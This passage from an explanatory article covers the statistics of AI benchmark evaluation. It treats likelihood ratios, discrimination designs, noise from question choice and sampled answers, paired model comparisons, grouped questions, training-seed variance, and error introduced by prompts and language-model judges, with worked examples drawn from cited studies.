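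A more satisfying reply is to average over all the possible trick packs. Nobody had singled out the ace of diamonds before the draw, so the theory to test is that the pack consists of 52 copies of some card, with each card equally plausible. That theory gives the ace of diamonds a probability of 1/52, as does a normal pack, so the ratio is 1 to 1. An AI researcher who sees a score and then thinks up an exact theory to match it is doing the same thing as someone who chooses the trick pack after seeing the card.

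### When more questions stop helping

The derivations so far assume that s shrinks as the sample grows, but systematic error doesn't shrink. Suppose the evaluator thinks a faulty answer key or an unsuitable prompt has shifted the score by an unknown amount, typically about 3 points in either direction. If that uncertainty also follows roughly a bell curve, the total error is √(s² + 3²). This is always at least 3 points, so the separation between theories 5 points apart can't exceed 5/3, or about 1.67.

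The separation is 1.50 with 1,000 questions and 1.65 with 10,000, and it cannot exceed 1.67, however large the sample. At 1.67, the expected ratio is 4 to 1, and the chance of reaching 10 to 1 is about 29%. To raise that chance to 80%, the evaluator would have to bring the systematic error below 1.6 points, however many questions the company paid for. An allowance of 3 points for systematic error is reasonable for a benchmark that nobody has checked, since the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam moved scores by more than twice that on average.

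An evaluator who knows the size of an error can subtract it. Otherwise, measuring in several ways whose errors are unrelated may help. Four benchmarks with separate answer keys, each with 3 points of systematic error, have a combined systematic error of 1.5 points if their errors are independent. That would be just small enough to separate theories whose predictions differ by 5 points.

Some theories predict the same value. For example, the theory that the company's method works and the theory that test questions leaked into the training data may both predict 70%. The distance D is then zero, so the separation is zero at any sample size and the likelihood ratio is always 1. The test result should therefore not change the odds people give the two explanations.

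Strong evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for strong evidence for a related one. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) uses the example of a fingerprint that would match an innocent person by chance one time in a million. A match is a million times more likely if the accused left the print than if someone else did, but it does not favour guilt over innocence by that ratio, because the accused would have left the same print by touching the object on an innocent visit.

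Separating such theories requires a measurement for which they predict different results. The company could test the model on new questions written after training has finished. If the method works, the model should still score about 70%, but if its gain came entirely from leaked questions, it should fall back to 64%. The predictions now differ by 6 points, and about 580 questions give an 80% chance of reaching 10 to 1.

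### Measuring where theories disagree most

Statisticians have developed this idea into a theory of experimental design. Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a widely used method in 1975. The researcher assumes that one theory is true. For each possible set of measurements, the researcher adjusts the rival theory's free parameters to match the first theory's predictions as closely as possible. The best set is the one that leaves the largest mismatch after this adjustment.

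Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, work through an example in which the true relationship is the curve y = 1 + x + x³, for x between −1 and 1, and the rival is a straight line of any height and slope. The line that stays closest to the curve is y = 1 + 1.75x. The gap between them, x³ − 0.75x, is largest in size at x = −1, −½, ½ and 1, where it is a quarter of a unit. The best experiments for telling the curve from a line measure only at those points, for example with a third of the measurements at each of the two inner points and a sixth at each end.

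Measurements at badly chosen points can fail to separate the two theories at all. The same line crosses the curve at x = 0 and at about −0.87 and 0.87. A researcher who measured only at those three points could take a million readings and still find that the straight line fitted perfectly.

An AI evaluator can use the same reasoning to choose questions. Suppose one colleague thinks the new method adds 6 points on every kind of question, and another thinks it adds 12 points on questions that need several steps and nothing on the rest. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the two theories predict the same overall score. The evaluator can score the two kinds separately without adding questions, and the theories' predictions then differ by 6 points on each kind.

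George Box and William Hill's 1967 method chooses experiments one at a time and can handle more than two theories. The researcher gives each theory a probability, picks the experiment expected to reduce the uncertainty about which is true, and updates the probabilities after each result. *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) explains that Box and Hill used an upper bound on this reduction because the exact value is hard to compute. The bound adds up how well the experiment would separate each pair of theories, with more weight on pairs in which both theories remain probable. For bell-curve errors, the value for one pair depends on d²/2.

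Choosing which measurement to take next can greatly reduce the data needed. Meeter and colleagues simulated a set of coins in which one lands heads 45% of the time and the others 50%, and tossed coins until the leading candidate for the odd coin was 99 times as likely as the next. Here, Box and Hill's rule is to toss whichever coin currently looks most likely to be the odd one. With three coins, the rule took an average of 1,518 tosses, compared with 2,695 when the simulation picked coins at random. With twelve coins, the rule took 6,060 and random choice took 24,206, and none of the runs with either number of coins ended with the wrong coin.

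These designs depend on what the researcher assumes at the start. Atkinson and Fedorov's approach needs parameter values for the theory assumed to be true, and *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) warns that the chosen measurement points can change a lot if those values are wrong. Atkinson and Fedorov had already suggested averaging over plausible values or preparing for the worst one. Dette and Titoff note that the best design for telling two theories apart often has too few measurement points to estimate all the parameters of the larger theory. A company that wanted both to test the new method and to describe its effects in detail would need a compromise between the two goals.

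### Is 10 to 1 the right standard?

Ten to one is a convention, and statisticians don't agree on what to call it. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (Dudbridge, 2022) compares four scales. Harold Jeffreys put 10 to 1 on the border between "substantial" and "strong" evidence, Steven Goodman called it "moderate", and Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery called anything between 3 and 20 "positive". All of them appealed to personal experience. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) finds no good argument for Jeffreys's scale and questions whether the same Bayes factor means the same strength of evidence in very different settings.

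Dudbridge tries to replace the labels with a natural unit. Evidence changes a probability most when the probability is near 50%, and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%. The transition between these large and small effects is sharpest at about 21% and 79%. One unit is the evidence needed to move from even odds to 79%, a ratio of 3.73 to 1, so 10 to 1 is about 1.75 units. The unit is clearly defined, but someone still has to decide how many units are enough to separate two theories.

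Whatever label it is given, a ratio of ten to one also limits how often evidence can mislead. Turing noticed that if a theory is true, the ratio against it averages exactly 1 over all possible results. The ratio can therefore be 10 or more in at most a tenth of cases, or the average would be too high. Good's *List of Properties* gives the general rule: the chance of evidence of at least g to 1 against a true theory is at most 1/g. For two exact predictions and bell-curve errors, the chance of evidence of at least 10 to 1 against the true theory is much lower, at most 1.6%.

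The required sample size also grows much more slowly than the threshold. For theories 5 points apart at 70% accuracy, an 80% chance of reaching 3 to 1 takes about 540 questions. Reaching 10 to 1 takes about 830, 20 to 1 about 990, and 100 to 1 about 1,340. A threshold of 100 to 1 therefore requires about two and a half times as many questions as 3 to 1. Reducing the gap from 5 points to 2 multiplies the number by more than six at any of these thresholds.

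A similar standard from psychology does not use likelihood ratios. Davis-Stober, Dana and colleagues (2024), in *Better Accuracy for Better Science*, imagine two laboratories that test the same treatments. The second has a software fault that swaps the labels "treatment" and "control" at random half the time. It finds significant differences exactly as often as the first, but its conclusions about their direction are worthless. The standard is that a field's honest results are not accurate enough if they are hard to distinguish from the second laboratory's.

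They compare the laboratories by the average squared error of their estimates. The second laboratory's error is 1 + d² times the first's, where d is the true effect divided by its standard error. They want this factor to be at least 3, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary", so d must be at least 1.41. Because a researcher doesn't know the true effect, the whole 95% band must lie above 1.41. This requires a separation of about 3.4 standard errors, which corresponds to 92% power instead of the usual 80%.

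One of their examples is a study with 50 people in each group and an estimated effect of half a standard deviation. The result is significant (p = 0.014), but the band around the factor runs from 1.25 to 20.8, so the estimate could be "anything from a blind guess to a statement of fact". The problem is common. In five of the six research fields that Davis-Stober and colleagues examined, the median study had between 11% and 16% power to detect a small effect, which corresponds to a factor below 2.

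Their 3.4 is close to the 3.15 derived above. The agreement is partly luck, because each figure depends on a chosen threshold and their standard concerns the accuracy of one estimate rather than a choice between two theories. Still, both standards are well above what statistical significance requires.

The stronger objection to a fixed threshold is that it ignores how plausible the theories were beforehand. If the company's engineers have tried a hundred similar methods and only one has worked, the odds against the new method start at about 100 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in its favour only reduces them to about 10 to 1. The consequences of a mistake also matter. A ratio of 3 to 1 might be enough to justify a second, cheap experiment, but the company should want a much higher ratio before it retrains all its models.

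## Benchmark noise from the choice of questions and from sampled answers

The standard error formula treats each answer as an independent coin toss. Researchers can check how much scores really vary by repeating the test on the same model.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported bug in a real program. They combined three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two settings of the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One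 agent averaged 31.4%, but someone who ran it once could have reported anything from 28.8% to 32.4%.

At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same answer every time, but the scores varied at least as much as before. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause tiny differences. Because an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, two runs soon diverge.

The agent that averaged 31.4% had a standard deviation of 1.0 point across its ten runs, but the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that accuracy on 500 tasks. The standard error is larger because it also includes the variation from drawing 500 new tasks each time, while Bjarnason and colleagues reran the same 500.

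### Splitting the variance

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* introduced this distinction to language-model testing in 2024. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had already made confidence intervals familiar, and Meta had just added simple ones to its Llama 3 benchmark results. Miller argued that some of Meta's intervals were too narrow and others too wide, and gave formulas that most later work builds on.

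Suppose a model has a probability x of answering a given question correctly, and x differs from question to question. On a test of n questions with one answer each,

variance of the score = [variance of x + average of x(1 − x)]/n.

The variance of x, the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, measures question-sampling noise, which arises because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. The average of x(1 − x) measures answer-sampling noise, which arises because the model might have answered the same questions differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two kinds of noise data noise and prediction noise. With right-or-wrong scoring, the two terms add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's overall accuracy.

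On a contest of 30 questions, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. Three very different models could have that same total:

| The model's chance of success on each question | Question-sampling noise | Answer-sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on half of them, 0% on the rest | 9.1 points | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
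| 50% on every question | 0 | 9.1 points |

An evaluator who reran the contest with the model in the top row would get the same score every time and might conclude that the score was exact. Real agents fall between the extremes. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts, 47.1% in none, and the remaining 37.4% in some.

Averaging several answers per question reduces only the answer-sampling noise. For the model in the middle row, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. If the questions are true-or-false and the model always gives its likelier answer, its variances change from those in the middle row to those in the top row. The answer-sampling noise disappears, but the question-sampling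 variance, which repeated answers can't reduce, triples.

### Comparing two models question by question

Most theories about AI methods concern a difference between two models. The choice of questions adds less noise to that difference if both models answer the same questions.

Suppose two models each answer about 80% of 500 questions correctly. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the variances would add, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.5 points. In a paired comparison, the evaluator compares the models question by question, and

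standard error of the difference = √(a² + b² − 2rab),

where a and b are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.7, this comes to 1.4 points.

Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.7, there are about 48 such questions among the 500, compared with about 160 if the results were unrelated. A 3-point lead, or 15 questions, is therefore 2.2 standard errors in the paired comparison and 1.2 in the unpaired one. The paired comparison requires both models' results on each question, so an evaluator who has only the two published percentages has to use the unpaired standard error of 2.5 points.

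Wang applied paired comparison to every pair of models with question-level results, more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks. Where models had answered each question several times, Wang also separated the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to sampled answers for each pair. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model had answered every question about 1,000 times.

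The total noise is easy to predict because, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so the 0.7 in the worked case is higher than an evaluator should normally expect. Wang explains that the same questions are hard for models of similar accuracy, so most of the question-sampling noise cancels. The randomness in each model's answers is independent, so it doesn't cancel.

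*Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026) and its website give these typical noise levels, in percentage points. The HumanEval row is for a model at 50% accuracy.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a paired difference | Paired difference, question-sampling part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 4 | 4 | 1–2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
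| SWE-bench Pro (software tasks) | 731 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The last column shows roughly how much noise would remain if the evaluator averaged a very large number of answers. On HumanEval, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, the question-sampling part of a paired difference is usually less than half the answer-sampling part. Temperature can change which part is larger. On CRUXEval, which asks models to predict what short programs do, answer-sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

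The two smallest figures in the table are somewhat suspect. A question-sampling part of 0.22 points on SWE-bench Verified would mean that two agents' chances of success correlate at about 0.99 across tasks. The public leaderboard also has only one answer per task from each agent, which makes it hard to separate luck from difficulty. The MATH500 result comes from much better data.

Wang also compared two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training). On SWE-bench Verified with one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. An unpaired comparison of the same data showed no clear difference.

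Enough averaging can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 7 points, too large to tell the models apart. Thousands of answers would show that the second is better. But if each model gave its own most common answer to each question, both would score 100%. Meehl's problem applies here too, because a test sensitive enough to find any difference can support a theory that predicts only "some improvement".

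### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent draws, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller therefore recalculated some standard errors for Anthropic's models with a method from the social sciences that accounts for groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has ten versions of each of 250 school mathematics problems, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

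If each group has m questions, grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results on two questions from the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template. A small model took repeated tests of 100 problems. When every problem came from a different template, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When ten templates supplied ten problems each, the standard deviation was 9.2. An evaluator who ignored the templates would have reported nearly the same 95% band in both cases. It contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

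For SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical ρ of only 0.034, but each project supplies many tasks. If each supplied an equal share of about 42, the variance would more than double, and a standard error of 2.2 points would become about 3.4. The projects differ in size, which makes the increase larger. The correction matters for a theory about software in general, but not for a claim about those 12 projects. Wang's figures don't include it.

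An evaluator usually estimates the correction from the test's own groups, but this estimate is unreliable when there are few groups. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two projects and resampled whole projects, the 95% bands contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one project they never contained it. Taking ρ from the public results of ten earlier systems restored coverage to about 95%.

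### Bands on small benchmarks

Contests and agent tests often have fewer than 100 questions. The usual error band is unreliable for tests this small, even when the questions aren't grouped, because it assumes a bell curve. AIME, a US mathematics contest, has 30 problems a year. A model that solves 29 of them gets a band from 90% to 103%, and scores of 27 and 28 also give bands that go past 100%.

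The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 83% to 99%, and a credible interval is almost identical if every accuracy is assumed equally plausible beforehand. The usual band would therefore wrongly rule out a true accuracy of 85%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated more complicated small tests. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed answers thousands of times, was no more reliable than the usual formula. When questions came in groups, Miller's adjustment also gave error bars that missed the true accuracy too often. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every sample size they tried. Paired comparisons showed the same pattern. Bowyer and colleagues concede that the usual formula is fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

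### A correct error bar for the wrong question

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, train a small model without an answer key. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem. The researchers show a frozen copy of the model a solution that reaches the most common final answer, then train the original to match the copy's word choices.

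To check their scores on AIME, they repeated the test with three sampling seeds, which fix the random choices a model makes while answering. The standard deviation across seeds was between 0.7 and 1.2 points. Each score already averaged 32 answers per problem, so this is a good estimate of the noise that remains from sampling answers, but it doesn't include noise from the choice of problems.

The untrained model scored 32.5% on AIME 2024 and failed 13 of the 30 problems in all 32 attempts. This spread in difficulty implies a question-sampling standard error of at least 5 points, whatever the model's success rates on the other 17 problems. That is more than six times the 0.8 points by which its score varied between seeds. A reader who treated the 0.8 points as the uncertainty in the model's mathematical ability would reject many theories that could easily be true.

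Gkountouras and colleagues avoid that mistake in their main comparisons by resampling the problems. Wang accuses the creators of Terminal-Bench of making it. Terminal-Bench has agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and Wang says its confidence intervals reflected only repeated runs on the same tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks in the current version. If an agent's chances of success were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across these tasks, its score would still have a margin of error from question sampling of about 7 points either side, even with unlimited repeats.

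An error bar can legitimately leave out question-sampling noise when the claim concerns only the questions on the test. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are public and a set of important open problems. If an AI system proves a famous conjecture, the result matters regardless of how the system would have done on other conjectures. The same reasoning applies when a company wants to know whether an update has broken its agent on a fixed list of tasks. In some of their experiments, Gkountouras and colleagues train on the test problems themselves, without the answers. They need to allow only for answer-sampling noise to claim that the score on those problems rose, but they need to allow for both kinds of noise to claim that the method works on contest problems in general.

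### Computing power and time limits

An agent's score also depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources (p < 0.01), which can exceed the gap between the top places on a leaderboard. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing the memory and time limits raised scores on the same benchmark by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from five of the 89 tasks, together worth 5.6 points, that agents solved reliably once they had enough time.

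Some of this noise is random. Slow responses from the model's provider use up the agent's time, as do slow downloads when several tasks share a network connection. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) found that repeated results on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark, varied more than independent coin tosses would. If a bad connection spoils many tasks in the same run, a standard error that treats the tasks as independent will be too small.

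A strict time limit, on the other hand, is a systematic error if the theory concerns what the agent could do with enough time. It also affects some agents more than others. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the weakest agents on Terminal-Bench mostly ran out of time instead of finishing with a wrong answer. Their low scores could mean that they can't do the tasks or that they are slow, and rerunning the timed-out tasks with a longer limit would help distinguish the two explanations. The analysis also had to discard about 27% of all trials because something else in the set-up had failed.

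In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re also found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. Correcting them raised some scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). So claims about which agent was better were safer than claims about what share of the tasks an agent could do.

Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours for every task, so leading models rarely run out of time, and it requires new runs whenever the agents' resources change. Set-up problems can also keep tasks out of the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical trouble. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500.

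### What one claimed gain leaves open

Gkountouras and colleagues claim that their training also helps on problems the model didn't train on. After training on 83 problems from AMC, another US mathematics contest, the model's average score on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 rose by 4.7 points. A paired comparison that resampled the problems gives a 95% band of 2.0 to 7.7 points.

The gain was 7.0 points on the 2024 problems and 2.5 on the 2025 ones. The band for 2025 alone runs from −1.9 to 6.8, so that year's result is about as consistent with no gain as with a gain of 5 points. The combined band excludes zero, so luck in the choice of problems or in the sampled answers is an unlikely explanation. The following explanations all allow a gain of about 5 points, so the band can't be used to choose between them.

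- **Better reasoning.** The model may have learned to solve problems that it couldn't solve before.
- **More consistent answers.** The model may simply give its favourite answer more often, which raises its average score wherever that answer was already right. On the problems used for training, Gkountouras and colleagues have evidence against this as the whole explanation, because the model solved some that it had never solved in 32 attempts. The evidence from unseen problems is weaker. A version trained on 339 problems gained 9.2 points on AIME 2024, but its most common answers were right slightly less often than the untrained model's.
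- **Shorter solutions.** The test cut off every solution at 4,608 tokens (word fragments). When the researchers lowered the limit to 3,072 on AMC, the untrained model lost 8.7 points and the trained one 7.3. The limit clearly costs both models correct answers, and part of the gain might come from finishing sooner. Repeating the AIME test with a much higher limit would show how much.
- **Memory.** The original model may have seen the 2024 and 2025 problems before this training began, and the training may have made it better at recalling them.

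The researchers tested the last possibility on 29 problems from AIME 2026, which was released too late for any of the models to have seen it. The average score rose by 1.0 point, from 36.1% to 37.1%. If the standard error was about 2.1 points, as the earlier contests suggest, that result favours no gain over a gain of 4.7 points by about 4 to 1. But both values lie inside the result's 95% band, so the test was the right one but had too few problems to rule out either. About 60 new problems, or two more years of the contest, would give an 80% chance of reaching a ratio of 10 to 1.

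All these AIME results for the AMC-trained model also come from a single trained copy, so the bands don't include variation between training runs.

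## Score changes from training seeds, prompts and judges

For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent several weeks trying to explain differences between their scores before they measured the effect of the training seed, which was larger than those differences.

### One recipe, three seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, training them further on new data so that they would write out their reasoning in Greek. Accuracy barely changed. On 1,000 Greek questions, the best of 15 trained versions scored 76.5%, against 77.2% for the original model. The researchers blamed the training data and built five more data sets, but none of them helped.

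Then they trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The three scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling of answers contributed little to the differences.

Those scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the question-sampling error at plus or minus 3.4 points and the training variation at roughly twice that. Every difference they had been interpreting, between data selection methods, data sets or training schedules, was smaller than 7.7 points. The seed test overturned five conclusions they had already written down. A separate check on data selection was consistent with the seed test. They had expected the 15,607 best-structured examples to beat the same number of random ones by more than 2 points, but the scores were 69.5% and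 69.0%.

If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points. The largest single comparison was 6.3 points, about one standard error from zero. The researchers calculate that reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

Three runs are also too few to measure the variation well. The 95% band for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so "roughly twice" is a loose estimate. Two of the runs nearly agree and the third is far below them, which may be due to an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter. In the low run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so some of the lost accuracy may come from not following the format. All three versions reasoned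 in Greek, at similar length, so the main claim about the language of reasoning did not depend on the seed.

One effect on accuracy was unlikely to be seed luck. Six versions trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, while nine that also had a second phase with ordinary conversations averaged 66.7%. The first group scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0008). But the two groups had also used different mixtures of data sets. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared only versions trained on the same data set, p rose to 0.125. That comparison had too few versions for p to fall below 0.06, so differences between the data sets remain a possible explanation.

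### Re-testing claimed gains in reasoning

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones, has long had this problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) cite Henderson and colleagues (2018) on the harm done by results that nobody can reproduce, and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) on how sensitive these algorithms are to small changes such as the seed. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues then re-tested recent claims that reinforcement learning had improved language models' mathematical reasoning.

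The seeds in this study control how the model samples its answers, so score differences between seeds reflect sampling noise, not training variation. Even so, one model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points between runs.

One of the claims came from Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*. They trained a small model called Open-RS3 and reported a score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, or 14 of the 30 problems. That was higher than the 44.6% they listed for o1-preview, a much larger OpenAI model. Perhaps the training worked. But perhaps the reported run was lucky, or the model they started from was better than its reported score. These explanations predict different results if someone tests both models again under the same conditions:

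| Explanation | Open-RS3 on re-testing | Starting model on re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | stays near 47% | stays far below |
| Weak baseline | stays near 47% | rises towards 47% |
| Lucky run | falls back | stays far below |
| **Measured, average of ten runs** | **29.7%** | **28.7%** |

The re-test results are consistent with the lucky-run explanation. They rule out a gain of 17 or 18 points and a true score of 47% for the starting model. A small gain is still possible, because the two averages differ by 1.0 point with a standard error of about 2.1, which gives a 95% interval of about −3 to +5 points. However, Open-RS3 scored slightly lower than its starting model on four of the other five benchmarks.

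Open-RS3's original score of 46.7% may not have come from a lucky run alone. The model's ten scores had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the original score was 3.7 standard deviations above their average. Ordinary sampling would produce a score that high about once in ten thousand runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that moving an Open-RS model to a different computer cluster could shift its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. A favourable machine and a lucky run together could explain the original score much more easily than either could alone. The re-test did not reproduce that score, but it doesn't show what caused it.

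DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same starting point, passed the test. It averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024, 8.3 points (about 3.2 standard errors) above the starting model, and was also 8.0 points ahead on AIME 2025. Lucky answers and a weak baseline are therefore poor explanations of its gain. A lucky training run is still possible, because everyone tested the same trained copy, and ruling it out would require training DeepScaleR again. If its recipe varied between seeds as much as the Greek one did, which is only a guess, the 8.3-point gain would be about 1.6 standard errors.

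For other claims, a weak baseline is the better explanation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had reported scores for the starting model well below its official or independently measured scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when properly tested. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a forum version of the critique, they add that better prompts, answer-reading software and sampling settings could have produced the same gains without training. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine some of the field's strange claims, including that one training example can be as effective as a whole data set, and link the conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suits the task.

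A tight token limit can greatly understate a baseline's score. The original Qwen model in the Greek project scored 20.8% with a limit of 1,536 tokens and 77.2% with a limit of 4,096. The fine-tuned versions wrote much shorter solutions, so under the lower limit they would have seemed to gain more than 50 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos later used a control that deals with several rival explanations at once. They trained four copies of a model by reinforcement learning with the same data, seed and number of steps, but gave one copy random rewards. With real rewards, the share of answers missing the requested answer line fell from 24.1% to as little as 2.5%. With random rewards it was 22.1%, so training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to about 77% with real rewards and to 74.0% with random rewards. They made no claim about the gain from real rewards because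 it was smaller than the differences they had seen between seeds.

### How much the prompt matters

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the effect of prompt formatting. According to Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, it found that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. That was the largest spread found, and a typical one could be much smaller. More recent studies divide the total variation among its sources.

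Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts, ran each one 100 times per model, and had software score how original the ideas were and count them. The variance divided as follows:

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
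|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The choice of prompt affected originality nearly as much as the choice of model did, but it hardly affected the number of ideas. Four of the prompts made minor changes, such as adding spelling mistakes, while five tried to improve the answers, for example by telling the model to act as a highly creative person. The 36% therefore includes the effect of deliberate steering, and small changes of wording alone might account for much less.

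Messing found a much smaller effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt, and the terms involving prompts made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and software cut off many of the replies before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this wording because it didn't require the same kind of answer. Keeping it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

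Spreads of 76 points and 1.4 points can both be correct, depending on which prompts count as asking the same thing. A general claim that models are or aren't sensitive to prompts means little unless it specifies those prompts.

### Why more questions do not help

Many tests use another language model to judge the answers. A lenient judge, like an unsuitable prompt, shifts the score by about the same amount no matter how many questions the test has.

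Messing writes this as a sum of variances. A simplified version, with N questions, V prompts and M judges, is

total error = √(q²/N + v²/V + j²/M),

where q is the standard deviation of a single question's result, v is that of the shifts between prompts, and j is that of the shifts between judges. Only the first term contains N. Messing's full formula also has terms for particular combinations. A wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others, for instance, does average out as questions are added.

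The company's new model has an accuracy of 70%, so q for a right-or-wrong result is √(0.70 × 0.30), or 46 points. Suppose that reasonable prompts typically shift the score by 2 points and reasonable judges by 3, and that the company wants to know the accuracy averaged over all reasonable prompts and judges.

| Questions | Usual standard error | Total error, one prompt and one judge | Chance that the usual 95% band contains the true value | Total error, five prompts and three judges |
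|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 88% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 54% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 20% | 2.0 |

With one prompt and one judge, collecting more data makes the usual error band less trustworthy, because the band narrows around the wrong number. At 10,000 questions, the total error is about eight times the usual standard error. The systematic-error ceiling also applies here, but the company can lower it by using more prompts and judges.

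Messing saw the same decline in simulations based on real comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With one prompt and one judge, the usual 95% band did reasonably well at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 it contained the average over 15 combinations of prompt and judge only 78% of the time.

The largest source of error differs from test to test. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score, and the main effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Most responses were clearly safe, but the judges disagreed about a few borderline ones. Using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error roughly in half. Running everything eight times and using five prompts would cost 13 times as much and reduce the error by only about another 5%.

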